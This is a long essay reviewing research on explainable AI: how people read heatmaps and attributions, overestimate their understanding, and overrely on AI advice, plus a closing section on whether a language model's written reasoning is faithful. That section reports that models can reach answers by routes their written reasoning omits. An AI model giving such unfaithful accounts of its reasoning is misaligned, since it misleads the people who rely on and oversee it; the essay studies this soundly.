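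The averages also obscure a split between people who learned the rule and people who didn't. With a perfect heatmap, 23 of the 51 people got at least 16 out of 20 right. Someone guessing would do this about six times in a thousand, so nearly all of them must have learned something. Many of the others stayed close to chance. In the 70 and 55 per cent groups, nobody scored above 75 per cent. Moving the heatmap mainly reduced the number of people who learned the rule, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

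Of the 23 people who predicted best with a perfect heatmap, only 12 said that the AI used peaks and valleys. Nine named something else, such as the overall trend, and two reported no pattern. Some of these 11 may have been unable to describe the shape, but others may have learned to use the heatmap without correctly understanding the AI's rule. Across all four groups, 23 people wrote about the coloured areas but never mentioned the curve, so some may not have realised that the heatmap was meant to direct them to it.

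The experiment has two important limits. Every group had an explanation, so we don't know whether a badly placed heatmap is useless or worse than no explanation. People might have found some of the peaks themselves if the colours had not drawn their attention elsewhere. The AI was also simulated and always followed the true rule, so an accurate explanation of the AI was also an accurate guide to the task. A real network might rely on something irrelevant, as the husky classifier did, and people might reject a faithful explanation because it seemed absurd.

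These limits matter less for the finding that an accurate explanation is not enough. About half the group did not learn to predict well, even though the rule was simple and the explanation was perfect.

### How people read attributions

In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting how a model would classify wines and other items from five attributes, to find out how readers use explanations. Some explanations gave signed scores, which showed whether each attribute counted for or against a label. Others gave only the size of the scores that supported the model's decision and set the rest to zero. If the bank used the second kind to explain a refusal, a high income that had counted in the applicant's favour would appear not to matter.

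| Strategy | What the reader does |
|---|---|
| Adding up | Decides which way each attribute pushes and weighs the pushes against each other |
| Comparing on important attributes | Recalls earlier cases with similar values on the attributes that the explanation marks as important |
| Reading the scores alone | Looks for patterns in the importance scores and ignores the attributes' values |
| Using a fixed few attributes | Picks attributes that seem to matter in general and ignores the explanation |

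The third strategy is a mistake because the same importance score can accompany opposite decisions. An applicant's income may matter a lot because it is high or because it is low. One student decided that a wine belonged to a certain type whenever vinegar taint was more important than alcohol, regardless of the amount of either. The fourth strategy was common among students who found the explanations confusing. One student used the importance scores at first but stopped because they sometimes led to wrong answers.

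Students who saw signed scores all added them up. This works well, but it reveals the answer, because the label with the greater total bar length is almost certainly the one the model chose. In a larger online experiment with 335 people, those who could see signed scores made better predictions than those who never had explanations, but part of this gain may just reflect an ability to read bar charts.

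The tests without visible explanations are better evidence. People who had trained with either kind of explanation generally did better on these tests than people who had trained with none, which suggests that the explanations had taught them something about the model. But the pattern varied between the three datasets, and only about one participant in seven had trained without explanations.

As in their study of rules and weights, the researchers inferred people's strategies by fitting a computer model of human reasoning, here called CoAX, to their answers. In the basic version, a person predicts a new case by recalling earlier ones. The influence of an earlier case is

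e^(−αd) / √t,

where d is how different it is from the new case, t is the time since the person saw it, and α is how sharply they distinguish between cases. A case seen four times as long ago has half the influence, and the person forgets very old cases altogether. The predicted label is more likely to be the one with the greater total influence. Each strategy changes which details people compare, or replaces the comparison with a sum.

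When people could see unsigned scores, adding them up best matched what people did in 37 to 39 per cent of sessions, depending on the data. In another 22 to 35 per cent, people seemed to ignore the explanation and use a few fixed attributes. With unsigned scores, adding up gave the most accurate predictions and ignoring the scores gave the least accurate, except in the wine data, where the order was different. Of the people who had trained with signed scores, only 32 to 65 per cent continued to add up once the scores were hidden. The rest went back to a few fixed attributes, apparently because they could not remember in which direction each attribute moved the prediction.

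CoAX closely reproduced the groups' average scores, but the evidence that people used these strategies is weaker. The researchers chose the best-fitting strategy for each session after seeing the answers. On a measure that penalises flexible models, CoAX was only slightly better than ordinary machine learning models when people saw unsigned scores or none, and two of those models did better than CoAX when people saw signed scores. Its strategies are still plausible because they came from listening to students. A designer could use them to decide what to correct, and might then keep the signs on the scores and warn readers not to treat importance as a value.

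### Help with reading an explanation

If people fail because they misread explanations, they should do better when they can ask questions. Zhang and colleagues tested this in 2025 with 60 people who had no background in research on explanations. Participants looked at heatmaps from three image classifiers and picked the classifier they thought was most accurate. They then either reread the explanations or discussed them with one of two chatbots, and chose again. The chatbots were a general model that could discuss pictures and a version of it that Zhang and colleagues had trained on conversations about explanations.

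| Group | Correct choices before | Correct choices after |
|---|---|---|
| Reread the explanations | 45% | 47% |
| General chatbot | 46% | 54% |
| Trained chatbot | 46% | 67% |

The gain from the trained chatbot is large, although each average comes from only 20 people. Participants often asked very basic questions, such as what a deep learning model is or what the colours in a SHAP picture mean. Static explanations are usually made for readers who already know this. The chatbot helped even though annotators judged 13 to 20 per cent of a sample of its answers to contain errors, depending on the type of question.

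Since people could pass this test just by choosing the most sensible-looking heatmaps, it would be useful to repeat the experiment with forward simulation.

The type of heatmap made more difference than the conversation. Before the conversations, participants chose correctly about 79 per cent of the time with Grad-CAM but only 21 per cent of the time, worse than guessing, with Integrated Gradients, which scores individual pixels. Colin and colleagues found the reverse with leaves, where Integrated Gradients significantly improved predictions and Grad-CAM did not. One likely reason is that a broad patch of colour can point out an animal or a snowy background, while the veins and edges of a leaf need finer marks. If so, no type of heatmap will be best for every model, and a designer has to know roughly what the model relies on before choosing one.

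Support can also be part of the explanation itself. Rong and colleagues list a study of audio recordings in which counterfactual examples improved understanding only when the researchers added cues to them.

Applicant A is better placed to understand her explanation than most people in these experiments, because her application has only three facts, each with a plain meaning. LIME gave its clearest benefit with data of this kind. An attribution can name "missed payments" directly, whereas a heatmap over a fox's ears leaves the viewer to work out what matters about them. The bank could also help her understand by showing which way each fact pushed the decision, saying whom it had compared her with, and letting her ask what counts as missed. It would also have to check that the explanation was accurate for applications close to hers, since she cannot check this herself. But about half the people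 in Baer's experiment failed to learn a simple rule from a perfect explanation, so the bank should not assume that she has understood. It could test her understanding by asking what would have happened with one missed payment instead of two and comparing her answer with the network's.

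## Can people tell whether they have understood?

The bank would find it easier to ask Applicant A whether she understands its explanation than to test her. But perceived and demonstrated understanding often differ, usually because people think they understand more than they do. In the studies that Rong and colleagues surveyed, explanations tended to make people feel that they understood a model better, but had mixed effects on demonstrated understanding.

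### The illusion of explanatory depth

Most people think they know how a zipper works until someone asks them to explain it. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned a 1-to-7 scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. They wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. Their ratings were lower after they had tried to explain.

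Other researchers have found the same effect, though it can be small. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, asked 240 people to rate how well they understood six devices, explain one of them, then rate all six again. The average rating for the explained device fell from 3.99 to 3.60. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, also found the effect for devices, in three studies with a total of 607 people.

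Rozenblit and Keil found that people overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) lists four likely reasons. First, the parts of a machine have parts of their own, so it is hard to tell what a complete explanation would include, whereas someone asked for the capital of Mongolia either comes up with a name or doesn't. Second, people who can name the main parts may assume that they know how those parts work together. Third, people overestimate how much they will remember of something they have seen. Fourth, people recall facts every day but seldom have to explain a mechanism, so they get little practice at noticing that they can't.

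Some of the effect could come from the wording of the question. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that a person who asks how a wireless speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it, not how radio waves work. People might therefore rate their understanding of a zipper highly because they know how to use one. To address this, Meyers and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they told people from the start to judge whether they could say how each step causes the next. Ratings for the explained device still fell, from 3.47 to 3.11.

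AI decisions seem likely to produce the same illusion. Applicant A knows what the bank's model is for and which facts it uses, and she could easily mistake this for knowing how it combines them.

### Lenders who overrated their understanding

Chromik and colleagues tested this with a model much like the bank's. Participants played private lenders on a website that predicted each borrower's risk of missing a payment. The model used seven facts about each borrower. It was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees (here 100). SHAP explanations coloured a fact red if it raised the predicted risk and blue if it lowered it. Participants could also see predictions for new borrowers or for ones they invented.

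The researchers supervised 40 people by video call, and another 107 worked alone online. Everyone explored the explanations, described in 50 to 100 words how the model worked, answered eight questions about its predictions, and then saw which answers were right. After each stage, they rated their understanding from 1 to 7, where 4 meant they thought they knew the relative importance of the facts. The online group also gave an earlier rating, after studying predictions without explanations.

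| Average rating | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After predictions without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After describing the model | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering the questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing the right answers | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations raised the online group's ratings, but by the end they rated their understanding lower than they had before seeing any explanation. On average, they got 2.66 of the eight questions right and the supervised group got 2.85, while guessing would give about 1.9. People had learned something, but much less than most of them had thought. The test was demanding, since six questions asked people to place the predicted risk in one of five ranges. Everyone who took it had seen explanations, so we can't tell whether the explanations improved real understanding along with the ratings.

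### Data scientists and their charts

Technical training does not prevent the problem. Chromik and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues, in which data scientists and machine learning engineers took the charts from interpretability tools at face value instead of using them to find faults.

In the first part of that study, 11 data scientists examined a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. Some used SHAP, and others used a model whose charts show the effect of each feature separately. The researchers had built six common problems into the task. For example, they had changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which produced a strange spike in the charts at that age. Only four people noticed this problem, and on average people found about 2.5 of the six. Yet they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant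 who saw the spike didn't know why it was there but decided it made sense because "the explanation clearly shows it".

The researchers then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning, asking what the scores on the charts' axes meant. For charts that explained a single prediction, 5.6 per cent described the scores accurately and another 16.4 per cent were partly accurate. More than half did not understand the axis at all, and many of them mistook the scores for the model's predictions. Most users don't need to pass such a strict test, because they can see which bar is longest without knowing its units. But someone who mistakes a contribution to the prediction for the prediction itself has misunderstood what the explanation is about.

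### Satisfied with very little

The survey also tested whether people would accept charts that were wrong. About half the respondents saw charts on which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These people were as confident as the others that they understood the charts and that the explanations were reasonable. One of them explained the false chart with a story about education, marriage and income, and concluded that it made sense. The rearrangement did make people less confident in the model itself, but few people in either group mentioned any suspicion, and both groups generally thought the model was ready for use.

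The rearranged charts gave people a false explanation. The online lenders were closer to having no explanation, yet after a few minutes with a table of predictions they rated their understanding at 4.33 out of 7. They had some evidence about the model because they could compare borrowers, but nobody had told them which facts mattered or why. A feeling of understanding that arises so easily is weak evidence that an explanation has worked.

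People also tend not to notice what an explanation leaves out. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) compared four types of explanation and tested people on what each one stated and what it left unspecified. With the types they found easiest, people did well on the stated information and badly on the rest. A diagram of the model's structure contained a great deal of information, but people found it hard to understand and still thought it lacked detail. The bank's letter to Applicant A might be of the easy type. If it lists how much each fact counted, she may understand every line and wrongly conclude that the same fact would count equally for her neighbour.

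The source of an explanation may also matter. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may feel they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI, and that this illusion could grow if they mistake a source's shallow explanation for a deep one.

### When ratings match performance

The most precise recent evidence comes from the experiment in which Baer and colleagues varied the accuracy of heatmaps. After the test, participants rated five statements, including one that they understood how the AI works.

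With fully correct explanations, 59 per cent agreed with that statement. Agreement was still 40 per cent when the heatmaps were 70 per cent correct and 37 per cent when they were 55 per cent correct. That is about 38 of the 98 people in these two groups, although both groups' average accuracy was close to chance. But even with fully correct explanations, fewer than 35 per cent agreed that the explanations seemed complete.

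The five ratings correlated strongly with one another (0.65 to 0.83, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation), which suggests that people were mostly reporting one general impression. Averaged over the four groups, no rating had a correlation above 0.24 with the accuracy of people's predictions. In the group that saw fully correct explanations, the correlations were between 0.28 and 0.43, so even the best rating accounted for only about 18 per cent of the variation in how people ranked on the test. In the other groups, most were close to zero.

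In the two lowest groups, this is partly because scores differed mainly by luck, which no rating can predict. Luck is a weaker explanation in the group with 85 per cent correct heatmaps, where some people predicted well and others did not, but most ratings still had almost no relation to their scores. However, each group had only about 50 people, so a difference of 0.3 between two groups' correlations is only about one and a half standard errors. Another experiment is needed to test whether ratings are informative only when explanations are fully correct.

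If this finding holds up, ratings are an unreliable way to choose between explanations. They would be least informative when the explanations were faulty, and people using a real system rarely know whether its explanations are correct.

### What reduces the illusion?

The standard remedy is to have people explain something before they rate their understanding of it. In Chromik's experiment, this significantly lowered ratings in the supervised group, where 48 per cent of people reduced theirs. In the online group, 25 per cent reduced theirs, and the overall drop was not significant. The supervised participants spent 10.9 minutes on their descriptions, compared with 6.7 minutes online, so the exercise may work only if people put effort into it. But the researchers recruited the two groups differently, and other differences between them could also explain the result.

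Making predictions did not lower ratings in either group, but after seeing the right answers, 45 per cent of the supervised participants and 67 per cent of the online ones reduced their ratings. The size of the reduction depended on how many answers people had got right. Feedback does not always work. Baer's participants had it throughout their practice, yet more than a third of those with the worst heatmaps still said they understood the AI.

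There is also some doubt about the usual account of why explaining lowers ratings, which is that people discover gaps in their knowledge of the thing they are explaining. Meyers and colleagues found that people also lowered their ratings for things they had not explained, so trying to explain a zipper could reduce a person's confidence about snow. Some of the drop did not depend on explaining. In the second experiment, ratings fell by 0.19 points in a control group that copied out a description of a bedroom instead. Among people who explained a device, they fell by 0.36 points for that device and 0.44 for the others. In a third experiment on a wider range of topics, the drop was 0.21 points for the topic people had explained and 0.15 in the control group.

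Explaining therefore lowers people's ratings of their own understanding by itself, but a before-and-after comparison exaggerates the effect. Chromik and colleagues had no group that only rated itself repeatedly, so some of the drop in ratings after their writing task may have come from being asked again. And if explaining a zipper makes people doubt what they know about snow, their lower ratings are not necessarily more accurate, because someone who did understand snow would now be underrating themselves.

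The kind of explanation people give also matters. Kling's *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth* quotes Fernbach and colleagues' summary of their experiments on political policies. Describing in detail how a policy would work reduced people's illusion of understanding it, but listing reasons for supporting it did not. By analogy, the bank should ask Applicant A how her missed payments led to the refusal, not whether she thinks lenders are right to care about them.

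A warning can help a little. The blog Skeptophilia quotes Rozenblit and Keil's finding that telling people they would be tested reduced the drop in their ratings but did not eliminate it. Designers could also change the explanations. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) proposes giving people explanations that complement each other. It also notes that letting users explore a model does not guarantee understanding. The lenders in Chromik's experiment could explore freely and still overrated their understanding.

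### Why ask people at all?

Ratings do contain some information. In the survey of machine learning practitioners, people who were more confident that they understood the charts tended to be better at reading values from them, with a correlation of 0.49. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* similarly found that people's ratings of how easy an explanation was matched how well they had understood what it stated. If most applicants tell the bank that its letter is confusing, the bank should probably rewrite it before testing anything else. A high rating is harder to interpret, because people can read an explanation correctly and still not know what the model will do.

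Perceived understanding also matters in its own right because it affects what people do next. If Applicant A wrongly thinks she understands the refusal, she has no reason to ask the bank another question and may spend a year fixing the wrong thing. A test alone would show that she was mistaken but not whether she knew it. An applicant who gets the answer wrong will probably ask for help if she says she is unsure, but probably not if she feels certain. To find applicants who are wrong but certain, the bank has to collect both a rating and a test answer from each person, and it should ask for the rating before it reveals the right answer.

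## How does understanding a model differ from trusting it?

A person can understand a model and refuse to depend on it, or depend on it for years without knowing how it works. More trust in AI is a benefit only if the AI deserves it, though many researchers say explanations should make people trust AI. In experiments, people who saw explanations have often followed a model's advice more, including when the advice was wrong.

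### Trust, warranted trust and reliance

Suppose a loan officer makes the final decision on each application after seeing a model's recommendation. He trusts the model if he is willing to depend on it, and he relies on it when he follows its recommendation. He may follow a model he doubts because his manager insists, or overrule one he trusts because he knows something about the applicant that is not on the form. Reliance is easier to observe than trust, but is only a rough sign of it.

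Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that people always trust a model to do something in particular, which they call a contract. A person trusts a model to keep a contract if they believe it can and they accept being vulnerable to what it does. The officer might trust the loan model to predict defaults but not to treat men and women equally. To trust it, he must also have something to lose. If he already knows the right answer, he does not depend on the model, so he is not trusting it. Jacovi and colleagues therefore say that asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task does not measure trust.

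Trust is warranted if the model's ability to keep the contract causes it. To test this, researchers could measure the officer's trust, secretly make the model worse, and measure his trust again. If he trusts the model because its screen looks professional, his trust will not change. That trust is unwarranted even if the original model was excellent, though it would then do him no harm. Distrust can be warranted in the same way, and it is useful when a model cannot do what people want it to do.

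Lipton asks whether trusting a model means anything more than being confident that it is accurate. If it doesn't, a good test result is enough and interpretability serves no purpose. One possible answer is that people also care which cases a model gets right. They lose nothing by handing over control to a model that makes mistakes only where they would too, but they have a reason to keep supervising one that gets wrong what they find easy.

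Jacovi and colleagues give a similar example of a model that is right only half the time. Suppose the model is right for 90 per cent of employees and 10 per cent of self-employed people, and the bank has equal numbers of each. Its overall accuracy is 50 per cent, no better than tossing a coin. But an officer who understands this pattern can follow the recommendation for employees, do the opposite for the self-employed, and be right 90 per cent of the time. He could not work out when to trust the model from its overall accuracy alone.

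### Each without the other

Lipton describes a model by Caruana and colleagues that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. It rated patients who also had asthma as lower risk. This was true of the patients in its data, because hospitals had treated those with asthma more aggressively. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10 per cent of other patients died, while 5 per cent of asthma patients died with the extra treatment and 20 per cent would have died without it. The model's rating would be correct as long as asthma patients received that treatment. But if a hospital used the model to decide who needed the treatment, asthma patients would lose the care that had lowered their risk.

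A doctor who knew only the model's accuracy would have no reason to worry, but one who saw how the model used asthma and knew how hospitals treat asthma patients would not trust it to assign treatment. This second doctor could still trust it under a different contract, such as one to predict deaths while treatment stays the same.

A person can also understand a model without knowing whether to trust it. Jacovi and colleagues point out that someone without medical training could follow every step of a small decision tree for an expert medical task and still be unable to judge whether the steps were sensible.

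Doctors also trust some treatments without understanding how they work. Trials showed that lithium helps prevent relapses in bipolar disorder long before researchers had a settled explanation of how it does so, and doctors prescribed it because of those results.

### Is a good record enough?

Some people conclude from such cases that AI needs good tests more than it needs explanations. A drug trial measures the outcome that matters to patients, while a convincing account of how the drug works can be wrong. If an opaque model detects more cancers than a readable one, a hospital that insists on the readable one will miss more cancers. Jacovi and colleagues accept that tests can justify trust. They distinguish intrinsic trust, which comes from seeing that a model reasons sensibly, from extrinsic trust, which comes from its behaviour. A patient may likewise trust one doctor for citing good studies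 and another for a long history of correct diagnoses.

Tests support trust in a model only under conditions like those tested. Jacovi and colleagues say that the test cases must resemble the cases the model will handle later, that conditions must not change much in between, and that the score must measure what people want from the model. The pneumonia model could pass any test on past records and still be dangerous, because using it to assign treatment would change the conditions.

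A defender of testing can rightly answer that the hospital should have run a trial of the model in actual use, which might well have revealed the problem. But some asthma patients would have died first, and if asthma patients were only a few per cent of the total, better results for other patients could have hidden those deaths in the overall result. A doctor who understood the model could have foreseen the danger without a trial, or at least known to count the asthma patients separately.

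The comparison with medicines also supports opaque models less than it seems to. Doctors who prescribe lithium order regular blood tests because an effective dose is close to a poisonous one. Ferrario and Loi (2022) connect the value of explanations to this need for monitoring. They treat trust as "anti-monitoring", meaning that people trust a system to the extent that they rely on it without checking it. Doctors rely on lithium but do not trust it in this sense. A hospital that used an opaque model the way doctors use lithium would have to keep monitoring the model's results.

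A good record is also of limited use to someone who wants to contest a decision. If the bank's model is right 95 per cent of the time, Applicant A cannot tell whether her refusal is among the other 5 per cent. Lipton argues that a useful explanation must make claims that people could show to be false and give them a way to have the decision changed. The bank also needs more than a good record to find out who is responsible for a wrong refusal. It needs to know whether a clerk mistyped the applicant's income, the training data were faulty, or a manager chose the wrong objective.

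Tested reliability is a good reason to use a model when the tests closely match its use and someone will notice new mistakes quickly. It is a weaker reason when the model's decisions change the conditions it works in, or when its users never learn about its mistakes. Lending has the second problem, because nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

### How trust can rise while decisions get worse

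Suppose the bank tests its officers on 100 old loans whose outcomes it knows. The officers must say whether each loan was repaid, and the model's advice is right for 60 of the loans. One group of officers sees only the advice, and another also sees explanations of it.

| Result | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice, accepted | 54 | 57 |
| Right advice, rejected | 6 | 3 |
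| Wrong advice, accepted | 16 | 28 |
| Wrong advice, rejected | 24 | 12 |
| Total advice accepted | 70 | 85 |
| Total right decisions | 78 | 69 |

Officers who see explanations follow the model more and would probably say they trust it more, but they make nine more mistakes. They accept correct advice slightly more often and wrong advice much more often. Researchers call accepting wrong advice overreliance and rejecting correct advice underreliance.

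Whether such a change does harm depends on how good the model is. If p is the share of advice that is right, a is the share of right advice that people accept, and b is the share of wrong advice that they accept, then

share of right decisions = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b).

In the table, explanations raise the share of right advice that people follow (a) from 0.90 to 0.95, and the share of wrong advice that they follow (b) from 0.40 to 0.70. If the model's advice were right 90 per cent of the time, these changes would raise the share of right decisions from 87 to 88.5 per cent. Explanations can therefore look helpful in an experiment with a very accurate model when they have only made people more likely to follow its advice, whether right or wrong.

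Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object to judging reliance by outcomes. Suppose a loan officer has two applicants who are identical on paper. The model predicts that both will repay, the officer follows it both times, and only one applicant repays. Judged by outcomes, he was right to follow the model in one case and wrong in the other, though he had no way to tell them apart. Fok and Weld would instead judge him by whether he follows the model when it is more likely than he is to be right. This standard is fairer to the officer, but researchers still need to count outcomes over many cases to learn whether explanations improve decisions.

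### Do explanations help people overrule a model?

Early studies often reported that people made better decisions with explanations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in these studies was usually much more accurate than the people. In one experiment on the fat content of meals, for example, the AI's advice and explanations greatly improved people's answers, but people would have done slightly better by always agreeing with the AI.

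Bansal and colleagues used models about as accurate as people. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered reasoning questions from a law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw explanations, which highlighted influential words in the reviews or gave a short argument for an answer to the test question. On the reviews, participants could earn an extra bonus only by beating the AI, which gave them a reason to think for themselves.

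For beer reviews, the AI was right 84 per cent of the time and unaided people 82 per cent. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89 per cent of the time, better than either alone. Those who also saw an explanation of the recommended answer were right 88 per cent of the time, not a significant difference. Explanations did not significantly improve overall accuracy on the other two tasks either. For beer reviews and law school questions, they tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

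Book reviews were an exception, since explanations helped people there even when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI made most of its mistakes on reviews that people found easy. Participants learned the right answer after each review, so obvious mistakes may have made them more careful.

The law school questions are weak evidence about understanding a model. One of the researchers wrote the arguments, including those for wrong answers, with the help of a test preparation book. The arguments did not describe what the AI had done, so nobody could have learned from them what caused its recommendation. The experiment shows that a well-written argument can persuade people of a wrong answer, which is a risk whether or not the argument is faithful to the model.

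People might ignore explanations because thinking about each one takes effort. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried to make people think more about them. They asked 199 people to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictures of meals. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to make their own decision first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. The researchers call these steps cognitive forcing. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

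| Meals | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Cognitive forcing helped people catch more of the AI's mistakes, but they still did much worse on the meals where the AI was wrong than people who had no AI. It made no difference to the overall result. The figures imply that when the AI was right, people picked the correct ingredient about 72 per cent of the time if they saw its suggestion at once and 67 per cent with cognitive forcing, which roughly cancelled the gain from catching mistakes. People who said they trusted the AI more tended to follow its wrong suggestions more, but not its right ones. Every group with an AI saw explanations, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the explanations themselves caused overreliance.

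More recent studies have found a similar pattern, with some gains. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people to decide on eight loan applications each. Explanations that scored the applicant's features did not make people more accurate than other kinds of help. Counterfactual explanations improved accuracy, although people found them harder to understand. Accuracy improved mainly when the AI was right, because people followed it more, so the gain is not evidence that they got better at overruling it.

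Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge the prices of used cars with advice from an AI that was right 75 per cent of the time. Written explanations made their decisions more accurate, but also made them follow the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. Because the AI was usually right, following it more often would improve accuracy even if people were no better at spotting its mistakes.

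The same experiment produced a clear case of unwarranted trust. The AI combined one assessment based on photographs with another based on the car's specifications. People who could see both assessments followed the AI's advice more when the two agreed, even though the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was no more accurate in those cases. The mistake was understandable, because agreement between two sources is often good evidence in everyday life. But seeing more of how the AI reached its answer made people more confident without helping them find its errors.

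Explanations can also change what people feel or do without improving their decisions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people were right 37.0 per cent of the time alone, 49.8 per cent after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8 per cent after also seeing an explanation. The explanation still made them more confident. The reported statistics imply only about 27 participants, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that the style of an explanation affected how often people followed the AI but had no significant effect on their accuracy. People followed the AI more often when they saw a neutral or mildly persuasive explanation than when they saw only its prediction, while extremely persuasive explanations seemed to discourage them from following it.

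### Explanations that let people check the answer

*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking, divides attempts to reduce overreliance on AI into two groups. Some encourage people to weigh the evidence themselves, and others help them understand the AI and how reliable it is. The best results so far come from explanations that make the answer itself easy to check.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people overrely on AI when checking its answers takes too much effort. They tested this with mazes, asking people which of four exits was the real one. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. For some people, it also highlighted a path to that exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

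In the first experiment, with 340 people, highlighted paths made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but they reduced overreliance in large ones. A large maze takes a long time to solve, while following a highlighted path is fairly quick. When the researchers described the path in words ("left, up, right"), it was tedious to follow, and people overrelied as much as those with no explanation. In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer. That group had only 15 people, who each saw three wrong answers, but the result is unsurprising, because the color change made mistakes obvious.

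In an experiment with 114 people, participants also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. This supports the idea that people decide whether checking is worth the effort. It also suggests that studies with low pay may exaggerate how much professionals would overrely, though a busy loan officer may also have little time to check.

Fok and Weld propose that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they help people verify the answer. They list 29 results from earlier research. In the five where an explanation let people check the answer, people working with AI did better than either people or the AI alone. People working with AI did better in only three of the other 24, and in those three they did equally well with only a recommendation and a confidence score.

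The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves classified the explanations after the results were known. The tasks also differed. The five successes included mazes and trivia questions, which have answers people can look up or work out, while many of the failures involved predicting whether someone would commit a crime or repay a loan. Vasconcelos and colleagues provide better evidence because they changed the explanation and kept the mazes the same. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large experiment on language models that supports the same pattern. Explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while citing sources reduced overreliance.

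The evidence people need to check a model's answer depends on the question. To check which of three exits is nearest, they would need the shortest path to each, not just a path to one. To check where Albert Einstein was born, they can rely on a highlighted passage if it comes from a trusted source and names the town. Highlighted words in a film review are not enough to show whether the review is positive, because the writer may praise the special effects and then call the film terrible.

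Checking an answer is different from understanding what caused it. In the maze experiments, the researchers drew the paths and no AI had solved the mazes. Participants could still use a path to check whether the answer was right, but there was no AI reasoning behind it to understand. For a single decision, Fok and Weld consider an explanation good enough if it lets a person verify the answer, even if it misdescribes the AI's reasoning. They think a faithful explanation that does not let a person verify the answer is of little help. They grant that faithful explanations can help people learn over time what a model is good at, and can help developers and auditors find faults in it.

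With the bank's original formula, by contrast, the loan officer can see how Applicant A came to score one point below the pass mark, so he knows exactly why the model recommended a refusal. He can also check that the bank recorded her income and missed payments correctly. But none of this lets him verify that she would fail to repay the loan.

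## Do a language model's own words let a reader understand it?

Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a large language model. The model writes a paragraph about Applicant A's income and missed payments, then recommends a refusal. If the loan officer asks why, it writes another paragraph. Both are in ordinary English, so he can read them without learning what the bars on a SHAP chart mean. But he will learn the cause of the refusal only if the text is faithful and he draws the right conclusions from it, and experiments have found problems with both.

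### Reasoning before the answer, explanation after it

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the two kinds of text by whether they come before or after the answer. In chain-of-thought reasoning, the model writes out its steps and then produces an answer from the question and those steps. In a post-hoc explanation, it answers first and then writes an explanation from the question and the answer. Today's reasoning models use chain-of-thought reasoning, writing a long text before they answer.

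An explanation that a model writes after its answer cannot have caused that answer, and can at best describe the cause accurately. Reasoning that the model writes first can be part of the cause, because the model uses it as input when producing the answer. But the model also processes the whole application, so its answer can depend on details left out of the reasoning, such as A's postcode.

Training does little to prevent this. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that the usual test of chain-of-thought reasoning is whether the answer is right, but a model can reach a right answer by a different route from the one it writes down. Chen and colleagues note that language models learn to imitate people explaining human decisions. A model trained on thousands of refusal letters might cite missed payments simply because refusal letters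 often do.

People's explanations of their own choices have a similar weakness. Šekrst and Geld describe a 2005 experiment by Johansson and colleagues, in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces. The researchers sometimes secretly swapped the pictures before asking participants to explain their choice. Many didn't notice and gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. The researchers later compared the wording of these explanations with the wording of genuine ones and found few systematic differences. They knew which explanations were false only because they had a record of the original choices.

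Such reports can still be partly accurate. In a 2021 study by Rebouillat and colleagues, people's reports reflected both internal evidence about their decision and misleading feedback from the experimenters, and the feedback mattered more when the internal evidence was weak. A model's text could also be partly accurate. To check, researchers need something to compare the text with, which they usually get by changing the input and running the model again.

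### Hidden hints

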